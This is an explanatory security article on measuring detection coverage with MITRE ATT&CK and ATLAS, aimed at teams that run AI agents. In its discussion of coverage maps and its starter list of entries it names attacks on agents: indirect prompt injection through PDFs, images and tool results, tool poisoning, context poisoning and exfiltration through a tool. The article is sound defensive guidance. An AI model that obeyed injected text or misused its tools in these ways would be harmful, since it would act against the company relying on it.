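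Many security teams report their coverage as a matrix in which a technique's cell is green if at least one detection rule covers it. This can be badly misleading, as MITRE found when it examined 144 rules that use Windows Security logs and are written in Sigma, a common format for sharing detection logic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. A follow-up on Volt Typhoon found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in what the rules detected and how well they detected it.

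*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the method behind this work. Attackers can carry out one technique in several ways, which Feffer calls implementations. To create a scheduled task on Windows, for example, an attacker might use PowerShell, edit the Registry or run a built-in command. If MITRE knows of eight implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's coverage is 2/8, even though the technique's cell on its map is green.

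Feffer also scores each rule for robustness and precision. A robust rule is hard to evade. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not robust, because the attacker can rename the file. A precise rule rarely mistakes normal activity for an attack. A team needs both qualities, and a rule can have one without the other.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A team might map a rule to Application Access Token (T1550.001) because it detects use of the agent's token from an unfamiliar address. That rule would catch an attacker who copied the token to another computer but miss one who used it through the agent. In ATLAS, the team might mark the cell for indirect prompt injection green because it filters emails for injected text, even though the agent reads PDFs, images and tool results without any check.

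MITRE's Detection Coverage Calculator automates the scoring, but Feffer describes detailed log mappings only for Windows Security and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that logs Windows activity in detail. A team with agents in the cloud will probably have to list the implementations by hand. The team can start with the routes by which text reaches its agent, since there may be only four or five.

BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports a study by the security vendor CardinalOps of more than 13,000 detection rules in hundreds of companies' SIEMs, the systems that collect logs and raise alerts. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire because of faults such as missing log fields. CardinalOps has an interest in finding such problems, and no company needs to detect every technique. But a rule that can never fire is a defect, and a coverage map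 based on labels will still count it as coverage.

Counting rules does not solve the problem either. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules four public collections have for each ATT&CK technique, which is convenient for finding ready-made rules, but ten rules for one technique may all detect the same implementation. A better map would use green only where a test has recently triggered an alert, and would include the test's date.

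### Keeping mappings current

Every mapping should include the release it uses, because an identifier without a release number soon becomes ambiguous. Intrinsec's guide, for example, states that it uses ATLAS v5.4.0, so readers know to check it against newer releases. The guide also calls its ATT&CK identifiers "stable", which is mostly right, but the changes in v19 show that readers can't safely assume it.

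MITRE has good tools for tracking changes to ATT&CK. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) describes ATT&CK Sync, a website that lists every difference between two versions. A related tool, Mappings Editor, flags a team's existing security control mappings if MITRE has changed the technique's identifier, name, description or mitigations. Someone still has to decide whether each flagged mapping is correct. A new name rarely matters, but a new description may mean that the technique no longer covers the attack step.

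A team can use ordinary software to compare two releases of the ATLAS data file, but it should compare the text of the entries, not their dates. In MITRE's July 2026 file, the first seven techniques and sub-techniques share a modification date of 27 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit. A filter on that date would flag many entries whose meaning had not changed. The collection as a whole also has that date, although it includes a technique that MITRE added in June.

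Most teams can review ATLAS quarterly rather than monthly, with an extra review after a serious incident, and still catch most changes. They can time two of these reviews to coincide with ATT&CK's two releases each year. After v20, for instance, the obvious task is to check whether ATT&CK's new entry also fits each step mapped to LLM Prompt Injection. Old incident reports should keep their original identifiers, with new ones alongside, so that readers can still see what the investigators meant.

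### What two catalogues cost a small team

ATT&CK Enterprise and ATLAS have 884 techniques and sub-techniques between them. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 74 hours, or nearly two working weeks, and a team of two or three people could use that time better. ATLAS accounts for only about 15 of those hours. Collecting agent records, writing rules and answering alerts take more work than reading. If an agent makes 200,000 requests a day and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, the team gets 200 false alarms a day, even if it has mapped the rule to the right technique.

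ATT&CK is enough for many small companies. It suffices if the company has no agents, or only a public chatbot with no tools and no access to private data. It also suffices if the concern is attackers who use AI to write phishing messages or malware, since the attacks on the company are still conventional.

ATLAS alone can be enough for a team that designs an AI product if someone else runs and secures the cloud account. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, puts ATLAS in its "Assess" category and recommends it as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). Thoughtworks has found that without such a vocabulary, teams often overlook risks or treat them as a formality. The developers can use ATLAS to decide which tools the agent should have, but whoever runs the cloud account will still need ATT&CK.

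When a company buys its agent as an online service, the vendor runs the model and its host, so the customer mainly controls settings, accounts and access to data. ATT&CK covers most of what the customer can monitor. ATLAS is mostly useful for deciding what to ask the vendor, such as whether it keeps prompts and tool-call traces, for how long, and whether the customer can get them during an incident.

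A company whose own agent has credentials needs both catalogues, though not all of either. It could start with 14 entries:

- From ATLAS: prompt injection (AML.T0051), text in a public-facing application (AML.T0093), tool invocation (AML.T0053), exfiltration through a tool (AML.T0086), context poisoning (AML.T0080), changed configuration (AML.T0081), tool poisoning (AML.T0110) and credentials in agent settings (AML.T0083).
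- From ATT&CK: Unsecured Credentials (T1552), Application Access Token (T1550.001), Cloud Accounts (T1078.004), Account Manipulation (T1098), Cloud Account creation (T1136.003) and Data from Cloud Storage (T1530).

The list takes just over an hour to read at five minutes per entry. The team can then add entries as its agent gains tools, or when an incident at another company involves a technique that would work on the team's systems.

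If such a team has time for only one improvement, it should reduce the agent's permissions rather than draw a map. Intrinsec observes that many known harms to companies come from standard intrusion methods combined with misconfiguration or overly broad access in AI features. Removing an unneeded permission takes no monthly upkeep, and it works whether or not the attack has an identifier.
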